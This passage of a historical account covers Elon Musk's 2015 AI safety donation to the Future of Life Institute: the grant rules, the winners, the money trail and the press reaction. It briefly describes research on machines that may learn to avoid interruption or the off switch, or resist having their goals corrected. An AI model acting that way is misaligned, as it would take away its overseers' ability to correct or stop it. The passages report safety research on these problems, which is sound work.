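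A SpaceX launch two days away complicated the announcement. The company hoped to land the rocket's first stage on a drone ship, which nobody had ever done, and did not want other news about Musk to distract from the launch. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers did not want media attention either. They agreed that Musk would leave out the dollar figure to make the announcement less newsworthy. Tegmark would hold everyone to secrecy for nine days if the rocket reached the space station, and Musk said he would need longer if it exploded on launch.

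When the panel discussion ended, Tegmark kept the panelists in their seats without telling them why and handed the microphone to Musk, who said he would donate a large amount of money to AI safety research. The audience applauded loudly and went to the banquet.

The reason for the delay is therefore documented, though only in one participant's 2017 book, and the details that can be checked are consistent with it. Fortune's *SpaceX*, an index of the magazine's stories about the company, has a January 5 headline about the planned landing at sea and a January 6 headline about an aborted launch. The rocket flew on January 10, but the landing failed. The pledge became public eleven days after Musk's announcement in San Juan and nine days after the original launch date. Tegmark may have been counting from that date, or the postponed launch may have delayed the public announcement slightly.

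Waiting also meant that the public saw the researchers' appeal before Musk's response to it. On January 11 Musk tweeted a link to the letter with the words "World's top artificial intelligence developers sign open letter calling for AI-safety research." Four days later he tweeted a link to the announcement of his gift. Tegmark does not claim that anyone planned this order, but it made Musk's public explanation much more natural.

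### The statement of January 15

In that explanation, Musk said that he agreed with the researchers, "so I'm today committing $10M". He had already offered the money by email on December 27, and had told a roomful of people about the gift eleven days before this statement. Despite his "so", the signatures on the letter cannot have caused the gift, because he had been considering it since about August and made his offer a week before anyone at the conference signed.

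By the middle of January, many mainstream researchers had publicly endorsed AI safety research, which may have helped keep Musk committed to the gift. In December he had doubted that the program would work, and Tegmark had won him over partly with the prospect of bringing such researchers into the field.

Musk was also closer to the letter than his statement implied. He had signed it, he advised the institute that drafted it, and he attended the conference where the participants finished the priorities document. The prospect of his gift had helped produce the agreement he cited. Tegmark writes that after the first phone call, the institute's team redoubled its efforts to find promising research topics and build support among researchers. The researchers' agreement was genuine, but the institute had worked toward it for most of a year, the last four months knowing that Musk might donate.

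The rest of the statement was cheerful. Tegmark said that he loved technology "because it's what's made 2015 better than the stone age". Russell, whose comments The Escapist reprinted, called the research "an intrinsic and essential part of doing AI research." In the passages that Siegel and The Escapist relayed, nobody mentioned superintelligence, extinction or demons. Headline writers soon invoked such dangers, as in Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015).

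Accounts differed on whether Musk had given the money or promised it. CSER wrote on January 15 that he "has provided" the $10 million. Musk himself used the word "committing", and a week later Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, a post on the institute's website, called it a pledge. "Pledge" was more accurate, because Musk had spread the first $5 million over three years in his email, and the institute did not open its application website until about a week after the statement.

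## The conditions on the money and the research it paid for

The institute released its request for proposals (RFP) on January 22, 2015, a week after the public announcement. It offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million for research projects of up to three years, beginning that September. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), later competitions would probably focus on whichever areas had gone best.

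According to Open Philanthropy, the round's other funder, Musk's contribution to the round could not exceed $6 million, and the institute had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years.

### Musk's conditions and the institute's

The even payments were very probably Musk's own condition. Open Philanthropy describes them as a restriction on the funding he provided, and his email of December 27 had already spread the first $5 million over three years. His reason is unknown. One guess is that he preferred to commit gradually, because only weeks earlier he had doubted that a safety research program would do any good.

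It is less clear who chose the $6 million limit. Open Philanthropy writes that the limit applied "from the outset" but doesn't say who set it. Holding back $4 million also suited the institute, which planned to spend that money on "the areas that emerge as most promising", according to its July announcement of the winners, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk had reviewed and approved the grant plans in San Juan, so he presumably accepted the limit even if Tegmark's team proposed it.

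The other conditions come from the institute's own rules, and nothing in them suggests that Musk asked for any of these:

- Overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, could be at most 15 percent. On a $200,000 grant, the university could keep $30,000.
- Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for small groups with a specific piece of research in mind. Center grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for setting up a research center on AI policy and forecasting.
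- The research had to make AI more robust or more beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities.
- Applicants could not relabel research that they were already doing. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) called this "fishing for money" and warned that the institute would stop funding any such project that slipped through.
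- A committee would look at each multi-year grant every year and could renew it, cut it, increase it or end it.

The Future of Life Institute said its grants were for research that would generally be too speculative or too long-term for the National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory to fund. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, and to split the rest equally between education and work on law, ethics and economics, though it did not fix these shares in advance.

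The grants went out through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity in California. In such a fund, the charity legally owns the money and an adviser, in this case the institute, recommends who should get it. The institute collected the applications and arranged the reviews, while the community foundation was to check the recipients, make the payments and deal with the universities' administrators. This probably saved the institute's volunteers a lot of paperwork, but it makes Musk's money harder to trace.

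### The trouble with paying evenly

The condition of $2 million a year made short projects hard to fund. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, but they generally wanted about the same amount each year, and all the projects were due to start together. Open Philanthropy found that the institute could therefore hardly spend its entire budget if it funded any project shorter than three years.

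An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that in the first year the institute gives $1.5 million to three-year projects and $0.5 million to one-year projects. The one-year projects then end, and the three-year projects cost $1.5 million in each of the next two years. The institute spends $5 million in total, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. It cannot avoid this by accepting more three-year projects at the start, because first-year spending would then exceed $2 million.

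Now suppose another donor pays for the one-year projects. The institute can give all of Musk's money to three-year projects and use the full $6 million:

| Illustrative case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money alone | $2.0M | $1.5M | $1.5M | $5.0M |
| Musk's money plus $0.5M from another donor | $2.5M | $2.0M | $2.0M | $6.5M |

In this example, half a million dollars without the restriction pays for an extra $1.5 million of research. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 worked the same way, although the real effect depends on how many of the winning projects were short. Its staff also asked some applicants who wanted one or two years of funding to spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed. Howie Lempel, a program officer there, helped with these budgets. In a follow-up review about a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy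 estimated that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help.

The restriction was one reason for the extra money. Another was that Lempel and a technical adviser had read the first applications and concluded that $6 million would leave out a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it expected to add at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the final selection meeting in late June, because that amount would pay for every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. A grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with the charity evaluator GiveWell, dates the formal award to August, after the winners were public.

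### Who chose the winners

The institute assembled a panel to screen the initial proposals, then invited the better applicants to submit full ones. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially. The institute never named the reviewers, as is normal in science, but it described those in the first round as highly qualified experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. A panel of scientists then ranked the proposals, and the ranking determined the winners.

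The rules gave Musk no part in this, and none of the accounts of the selection has him choosing projects or attending the panel.

Open Philanthropy had much more influence on individual grants. Dario Amodei, the technical adviser who read the applications with Lempel and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued that 11 proposals should go forward to the second stage. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy thinks these four would probably have been rejected early without him.

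The field was so small that the people running the competition knew many of the entrants. Daniel Dewey, who helped administer it, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which won a large part of the money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original version of Open Philanthropy's grant page, disclosed many such connections. For instance, one GiveWell analyst was a former colleague and friend of Dewey's, another had been MIRI's executive director, and two more shared a house with the person who held that post in 2015.

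Three members of the institute's scientific advisory board, Bostrom, Russell and Rossi, led projects that won grants totaling $2,117,727, almost a third of the money in the published list. Any competition on this subject in 2015 would probably have funded Russell and Bostrom, so this is not good evidence of favoritism. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the existing AI risk groups, but it had its own connections and was not a very independent judge. The best safeguard was the outside review, but the public cannot check it because the reviewers were anonymous.

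### The 37 grants

On July 1, 2015, the institute announced that it had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The applicants had together asked for $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Some no doubt exaggerated how well their work fit the theme, but nearly 300 applications was still a remarkable number for such a small field.

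The largest grant by far was $1.5 million for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", which Bostrom would lead. It was to be a joint center of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's CSER, which Musk advised. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the sum at £1 million and said it would pay for policy and technical research. In Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom said the center would study the strategic implications of AI systems that exceed human abilities in most areas, and the policies that could best reduce the risks.

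The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning." His was one of three projects on machines that learn what people want by watching what they do, so that nobody has to write down a complete and correct goal in advance. This approach is a direct response to Bostrom's paper-clip story, in which the written goal causes the disaster.

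Another of the three, led by Owain Evans at Oxford with $227,212, addressed the standard algorithms' false assumption that people always choose the best means to their ends. If a student keeps putting off an essay, an algorithm built on this assumption may infer that the student doesn't care about the essay. Evans and his colleagues wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning, and they intended to compare the results with what people said about their own preferences.

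MIRI received $250,000 for a project by Benja Fallenstein, "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests." Nobody could run experiments on a superintelligence, so the researchers planned to study simple mathematical models. They compared this to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. One of their models concerned a "corrigible agent," which would let its programmers correct their mistakes. A machine with a goal normally has a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal, because the changed machine would no longer pursue it, but a corrigible agent would lack this incentive.

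Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Many people used the phrase in debates about such weapons without agreeing on what it required.

One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that tries to forecast when and how AI might match human abilities. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the money, together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The project's researchers were comparing the power of the brain with that of supercomputers and collecting examples of sudden technological progress. AI Impacts, itself a beneficiary of Musk's gift, later published on its website the best evidence of how much the gift mattered, Farquhar's estimates of spending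 in the field.

Many of the other projects were closer to ordinary computer science. Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI's president, got $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. His system would detect unexpected events, avoid unsafe actions and ask a person for help. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon got the same amount to make complex systems explain their decisions. Michael Wellman at Michigan also got $200,000, to study threats that AI might pose to the financial system.

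Four smaller grants, totaling $448,807, paid for workshops, a summit on AI and jobs, and training programs. They made up about 7 percent of the listed grant money, roughly half the share the institute had expected to spend on education.

### What Open Philanthropy criticized

Open Philanthropy was very pleased with the program overall, especially with the number of good proposals on such an unusual topic. But its staff had also talked to applicants, who complained about things the institute could have done differently.

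The schedule was tight. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists a March 1 deadline for initial proposals, less than six weeks after the RFP came out. Full proposals were due on May 17, and the institute announced the winners on July 1. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy they did not understand which kinds of research were eligible. Others did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15 percent limit on overhead with their universities. Open Philanthropy thought that more planning and more advice from people who had run AI competitions would have helped.

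The RFP had suggested project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, but the institute told the finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. It did this on the advice of its expert reviewers, to fund more projects. Some applicants, who by then had to write up to 15 pages, considered withdrawing because the likely grant had become so small.

The published list is consistent with this pressure. The median project grant was about $130,000, often for several years of work. Ten of the 32 project grants were under $100,000, and none came close to $500,000. Open Philanthropy said in its follow-up review that it was surprised at how cheap the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

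Small grants have an advantage when nobody knows which ideas will work, because the same money pays for more attempts. Open Philanthropy believed it was too early to be confident about any research direction and wanted a wide range. But researchers with plenty of other funding may not bother to apply for small grants, and they may be the ones a new field most needs. Some strong first-stage proposals from leading institutions never reached the second stage. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly responsible, but never got the chance to ask the applicants.

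It also suspected that these withdrawals helped explain why the winners included little deep learning. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks, that of a $121,642 project at the Georgia Institute of Technology on understanding when such a network will be wrong. Titles are a crude guide, but this was an important gap. MIRI had also given little attention to deep learning, and a program meant to broaden the field could have done more to connect that field with the most successful method in AI.

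There was also friction between the two funders. The institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on which proposals deserved funding, so it had an incentive to make the applications sound good. Before the second stage, the institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many high-quality proposals it had. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They called these problems minor compared with the institute's strengths, and the institute's staff reviewed that assessment before Open Philanthropy published it.

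### What the research produced

By the end of 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. But the institute's own list of publications from the grants includes a technical report and a working paper, which had not passed peer review. The grants had funded only 15 of the workshops, and grantees just attended most of the others.

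Some of the papers were clearly about the problem that had worried Musk. One was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who had imagined the murderous antivirus program. The paper was supported by Bostrom's grant and concerned machines trained by reinforcement learning. Such a machine earns less reward if people often interrupt it, so it may learn to avoid them or the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong described a way to make the machine disregard interruptions when it learns, so that it has no reason to prevent them.

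Evans and his colleagues published two papers on learning the preferences of people who are inconsistent or poorly informed. At MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and others developed an algorithm for estimating how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted it. They hoped the algorithm would eventually help a machine reason about other machines as capable as itself. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

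Other work is harder to classify. One paper on the list, about the Fourier analysis of hash functions, sounds remote from human extinction. The Future of Life Institute explained that the method could give a system's reasoning formal guarantees, which fits the research priorities document from the Puerto Rico conference. But a researcher might well have written such a paper without the grant. After the program, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried about proposals that mention safety while continuing work the researchers would have done regardless. The institute had written a rule against this, but such a rule is difficult to enforce when reviewers can judge only from the applicant's description.

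The most detailed judgment of the results is Open Philanthropy's follow-up review, which left most projects unnamed to protect reputations. Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the program. Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, which it probably would not have funded. It also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, and that these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.

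These are rough impressions, and Dewey had low confidence in many of them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped to run the competition. Still, his review is more candid than the institute's annual reports, and it suggests that perhaps a third of the grants were clearly worthwhile by Open Philanthropy's standards. That is a respectable result for the first competition in a new field, but it also means that much of the money went to research that was doubtful or might have gone ahead without it.

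When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects would have gone unfunded without its money. After their first year, six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part had justified the money, but he was less sure they had justified the large amount of time he put in.

The grants may have done more to make the subject respectable than to solve any particular problem. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. But the foundation had approached him partly because of the 2015 open letter, so the grant competition may not have been the cause. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the program had encouraged DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund work on AI that can explain itself, but it had no specific evidence.

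Some grantees had a more practical complaint. Most of the projects ran for several years, but the institute funded them through a series of one-year grants because of the way it received its own funding. This made it harder for grantees to hire people and to get their universities to approve plans for later years.

### The second round, in 2018

The institute ran a second competition in 2018, which Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* described as the second round of the program from January 2015. It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In July 2015 the institute had pledged to spend the remaining $4 million on the most promising areas, and it evidently chose AGI.

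The second competition was much harder to win than the first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. Ten won grants totaling $2,000,036. Conn (2018) stated in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that Musk had donated the money and that both rounds were part of his original $10 million.

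The two largest grants were $276,000 each. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, got one for a program on how governments and others should manage advanced AI, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University got the other for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competing developers keep a safety agreement during a race to build AI. Two earlier winners also received new grants, $225,000 for Evans and $100,000 for Stefano Ermon of Stanford.

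These grants averaged about $200,000, roughly a third more than the average project grant in 2015, and only one was under $100,000. The institute may have learned from the earlier complaints about small budgets, or it may have had fewer projects it wanted to fund.

### Where the ten million dollars went

At least five different totals for the program are in circulation, and most of them are compatible once it is clear what each one counts:

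| Total | Where it appears | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| $11 million | A headline on the institute's website | Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant |
| About $7 million | The July 2015 announcement | The first round, rounded |
| $7.1 million | The 2015 annual report | The first-round budget, or nearly all of it |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 grants in the same report | The grants that the institute recommended |
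| $6.5 million | The institute's current page on the program | Possibly what the grantees finally received |

The Future of Life Institute used the headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*. For the first round alone, Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 made $7,186,000 available, close to the $7.1 million that the institute said it had awarded. The individual grants come to about $400,000 less. The annual report prints both figures without reconciling them. The difference may have covered the cost of administering the grants, or the institute may have kept some money back to increase successful grants later.

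The lowest total, $6.5 million, comes from the Future of Life Institute's page *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which describes the round as completed. The institute's committee could reduce or end a grant at each annual review, so the final payments might easily have been about $200,000 less than the total on the original list. Loose rounding could also explain the figure.

Musk did not pay for all of this, although some of the press gave that impression. If Open Philanthropy's entire contribution went into the 37 grants, Musk paid about $5.5 million of the first round and, with the $2 million from 2018, about $7.5 million in all. That leaves roughly $2.5 million of his $10 million not matched to any grant in either round. The gap would be $2 million if the institute used the full $6 million he allowed for the first round, and about $2.7 million if the $6.5 million total for that round is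 right.

The institute's tax filings help to establish what it received, but they cannot close this gap. ProPublica's collection gives the totals for each year without naming the donors:

| Year | Contributions received | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,106,459 | $1,704,686 |
| 2016 | $3,290,120 | $2,713,185 |
| 2017 | $2,304,798 | $1,952,106 |
| 2018 | $2,719,565 | $2,991,793 |
| 2019 | $2,382,596 | $1,278,585 |

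The institute did not receive $10 million from Musk in 2015, when all its donors together gave it about $2.1 million. Musk's full $10 million almost certainly had not reached the institute's own accounts by the end of 2018 either. Donors gave the institute $10.4 million from 2015 to 2018, including gifts from several donors other than Musk. Open Philanthropy alone gave $350,000 in general support in 2017 and 2018, according to its list of grants, besides whatever part of its $1,186,000 passed through the institute.

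The money could have reached the donor-advised fund, however. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, which drew on tax records, reports that Musk's private foundation gave the institute $10 million in 2015. This would fit the filings if the foundation paid the money into the fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for the institute's use, and the community foundation then released it gradually, as Musk's condition required. This reconstruction is plausible, but confirming it would require both foundations' records.

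The Future of Life Institute's 2015 figures suggest that the fund paid some researchers directly. The institute's annual report lists $2.9 million in project spending that year, 89 percent of it on research grants. That is about $2.6 million in grants, far more than the $1.7 million in total expenses on its tax return. The missing payments probably went straight from the community foundation to the universities, so they never appeared on the institute's return. The annual reports and tax returns nearly agree for 2016, at about $2.6 million and $2.7 million respectively, and for 2018, at about $3 million in both. By then most of the grant money seems to have passed through the institute.

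The timing also fits Musk's condition reasonably well. The institute called most of its 2015 and 2016 payments first installments on multi-year projects. It was still paying some first-round researchers in 2018, though most of the $3 million it spent that year went to the ten new teams.

Some of the last $2 million or so may have paid for running the competitions, although other donors helped with that too. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to the institute, mainly to organize a call for technical research on AI risk. The institute also received almost $2.4 million in 2019. Only $100,000 of that came from Open Philanthropy, and the filings do not show whether any of the rest came from Musk. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported that the Musk Foundation sent the institute $4 million in 2021. This looks like a separate gift, since the institute had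 already awarded half of the remaining $4 million from the original gift in 2018.

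## Press coverage and the standing of AI risk research

Much of the press reported Musk's gift as a defense against killer robots. *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015), a post on the car website Jalopnik, opened with a gory description of an "unstoppable, vengeful robot" attacking the reader's wife. The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) a day later. Engadget mentioned Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

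The articles were generally more sensible than their headlines. Jalopnik's writer joked that he had expected Musk to arm every American with a rifle that fires electromagnetic pulses, then conceded that a grant program was "more nuanced and less fun than that" and reprinted part of the institute's statement. The Christian Science Monitor explained Bostrom's idea of perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves what people asked for by means they never intended. A machine told to make people happy, for example, might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. The article also made clear that the institute did not want to halt AI research. Readers who continued past the words "robot uprising" would have gotten a reasonable idea of the worry, but not of the work on law, economics or software security that the money would also support.

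Musk himself took a joking tone when he tweeted the link to the announcement, adding, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I".

Press coverage mostly left out AI researchers. The Christian Science Monitor quoted Tegmark, Bostrom and Tallinn (a cosmologist, a philosopher and an engineer), taking the quotes from the Atlantic, Bostrom's book and a press release. Jalopnik quoted only Musk and the institute. Comments from the AI researcher Stuart Russell were available, and the gaming website The Escapist printed them. The most sober headlines came from organizations already involved in the subject. The robotics website Robohub wrote that the money was "to keep AI beneficial", and the Cambridge centre that Musk advised called it a "$10M research programme".

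Some reports also contained plain mistakes. Jalopnik told readers they could submit ideas through January 22, which was the day the institute opened the competition. eTeknix made a worse error in July, when the institute announced the 37 winners. Its article *Musk Donates $7 Million to Future of Life Institute* reported the grants as a new donation by Musk on top of the $10 million he had given in January, which would have brought his total to $17 million. eTeknix credited its information to iDigitalTimes, so it may have copied the mistake from there.

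International Business Times (2015) was somewhat more accurate. It wrote that Musk had "shelled out $7 million in grants" but further down correctly traced the money to the January donation. Neither article mentioned Open Philanthropy, which had added more than a million dollars. The institute's press release named both funders in the text, but its subtitle mentioned only Musk.

### The open letter and the donor's fears

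Talk of doomsday in the press began before the gift. When the institute published its open letter a few days earlier, the BBC and the technology website CNET presented it as a call to rein in AI research and protect humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily objected to this coverage, calling the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accusing the BBC of printing a falsehood. It also complained that reporters kept reusing quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom worked on AI, instead of interviewing someone who had helped write the letter.

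Popular Science interviewed two people involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had attended the San Juan conference and contributed to the letter, said its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer problems, such as that a mortgage company's software might break the law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Selman thought superintelligence was a subject for "a few people" to study. He doubted that computing power alone would produce it, because some problems grow so quickly that even enormous resources barely help. He was also unsure whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, which proved too pessimistic. The other interviewee, Viktoriya Krakovna of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

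Musk announced his gift the same day. In a video released with the announcement, he said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." The magazine had to add an update, and the writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps underestimating "just how panicked Elon Musk is".

Popular Science rightly pointed out that the letter's signers had not asked anyone to rein in AI research. But the institute had also accepted money from Musk, who feared the end of civilization, and it publicized his fears alongside the researchers' milder comments. Reporters who wrote about doomsday misrepresented the letter but were right about Musk's views.

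Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) discussed several kinds of risk in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published on a computing blog on January 26. Dietterich was then president of the AAAI, and Horvitz was a former president. They compared one kind of risk to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a helper follows a bad instruction literally. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles per hour and run over pedestrians. They put out-of-control superintelligence in the same category.

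According to a post on the forum Less Wrong, the BBC and others covered this article, which the poster read as playing down existential risk. Within about two weeks, news coverage had thus presented leading AI researchers first as alarmed about their own field and then as unworried by it. Yet Horvitz had served on the scientific committee of the San Juan conference, and Dietterich had taken part in it. The forum post's original title has since been replaced with *(misleading title removed)*.

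### The institute's campaign against the Terminator

Tegmark had kept reporters out of San Juan, but the institute could not keep a public grant competition from the press. During 2015 it tried to give reporters something else to write about. According to Conn, it held a media dinner in San Francisco on June 29, two days before it announced the winners, at which Russell and three others spoke. Meia Chita-Tegmark wrote for the Huffington Post. Tegmark appeared on the radio with Russell and Horvitz, and later with the grant winners Dietterich and Manuela Veloso.

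The institute announced the winners in the week that *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas. Tegmark said in Kumar's press release that the Terminator story was dangerous because it "distracts from the real issues", not because it might come true. In the same release, Dietterich presented his project on "unknown unknowns" as the next step in AI research. Early AI programs, he said, dealt with problems such as chess, where the programmer knows everything about the world, and from the 1980s researchers used probability to handle things they knew to be uncertain.

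International Business Times described several of the projects, including one on autonomous weapons and one on when a deep network will be wrong. eTeknix reported Tegmark's point about real issues, but first told its readers that "Maybe we won't see an evil Google robot army".

In October the columnist David Pogue published excerpts from an interview with Max Tegmark in Scientific American, under the headline *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Tegmark used much the same ant comparison as Daniel Dewey had, describing an anthill in an area that a hydroelectric project would flood. He also cited King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and could not eat as a result. Both stories clearly explain the danger of a badly chosen goal. Neither involves a robot rebellion, although the headline suggested one and the accompanying picture showed a robot arm.

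The institute was partly to blame. In its July release, it said that the program was starting as "high-profile figures including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking" voiced concerns about powerful AI. Reporters were supposed to stop thinking about the Terminator, but the institute gave them the names they most often connected with it. Without those names, though, fewer reporters might have covered the grants at all.

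### The critics of 2015

By March, Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) was describing two camps, one made up of Gates, Hawking and Musk and another that considered the doomsday fears overblown. The article mentioned the $10 million as part of Musk's case. This division was too simple, since many AI experts had signed the letter that Musk gave as his reason for donating. Still, quite a few researchers were certainly annoyed.

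Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He was more concerned about machines displacing workers.

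Ng's comparison combines two claims, that the danger is very distant and that nobody can yet do useful work on it. The grant program in effect tested the second claim, which does not follow from the first. The paper on interruptible machines that Bostrom's grant supported in 2016 was modest, but it made progress on part of the problem. Splinter also noted that not every AI developer agreed with Ng. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

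In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, worried that fear-mongering might turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed in the danger might attack researchers. Bengio later joined those warning about AI. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said in the same article that the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public.

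Musk, who had invested in Vicarious, had credited the leading AI companies with great steps toward safety. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) therefore asked Vicarious what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and the company answered that it was doing nothing. Musk may have had DeepMind in mind, but the reply made him look less well informed than he claimed to be. It also shows that people could sign the open letter, as the founders of Vicarious had, to support research on making AI robust while still considering superintelligence too remote to work on.

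Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, partly agreed with Musk. He told Popular Science that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted." According to a comment in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), LeCun said in a recorded talk that human-level AI was not near, but he agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues when it arrived and thought people should be talking about them.

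The bluntest complaint was TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accused Musk, Hawking, Gates and Steve Wozniak of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they did not understand. The article argued that a superhuman AI might find people interesting, find them mildly annoying, or want them all dead, and that it was a mystery why anyone gave the last possibility more weight than the others. This misses Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on the machine having any feelings about people. But someone who knew the subject only from talk of demons and Skynet could easily make this mistake, so the article is some evidence that the celebrity coverage did harm.

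### The Luddite Award and the replies

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. They won the public vote among ten nominees with 27 percent. ITIF (2016) argued that such alarmism could slow progress by discouraging public and private investment in AI.

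Its president, Robert Atkinson, nonetheless approved of Musk's spending. He found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe." He objected to Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Most of the other critics also objected to Musk's warnings, and none of those quoted here criticized the grants. If the gift hurt the standing of AI risk research, it was probably because it gave reporters another occasion to repeat the warnings.

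Russell and Tegmark replied on Christmas Eve, while the public was still voting. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they wrote that the goal was to keep AI beneficial so that research could continue, not to slow the research down. They noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age, had also seen possible problems with superhuman machines. They added that Musk had landed a rocket days earlier. The landing is a fair reason not to call him a Luddite, but it doesn't show whether he was right about AI.

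They had a better argument about timing. The hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was sensible to start even if nobody would need the answers for decades. This is also a reply to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. People could leave overpopulation until it arose if they could solve it quickly then, but a problem that takes fifty years to solve requires work long before it becomes urgent. The argument works only if early research is useful before anyone knows what the eventual machines will look like, and on that point Ng still had a reasonable objection.

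Russell and Tegmark pointed out that investment in AI had reached record levels since the debate intensified. Atkinson's press release gives no example of an investor or government that withdrew, though he could have answered that investment would have grown even faster without the alarm. The predicted loss of funding does not seem to have happened, at least in 2015.

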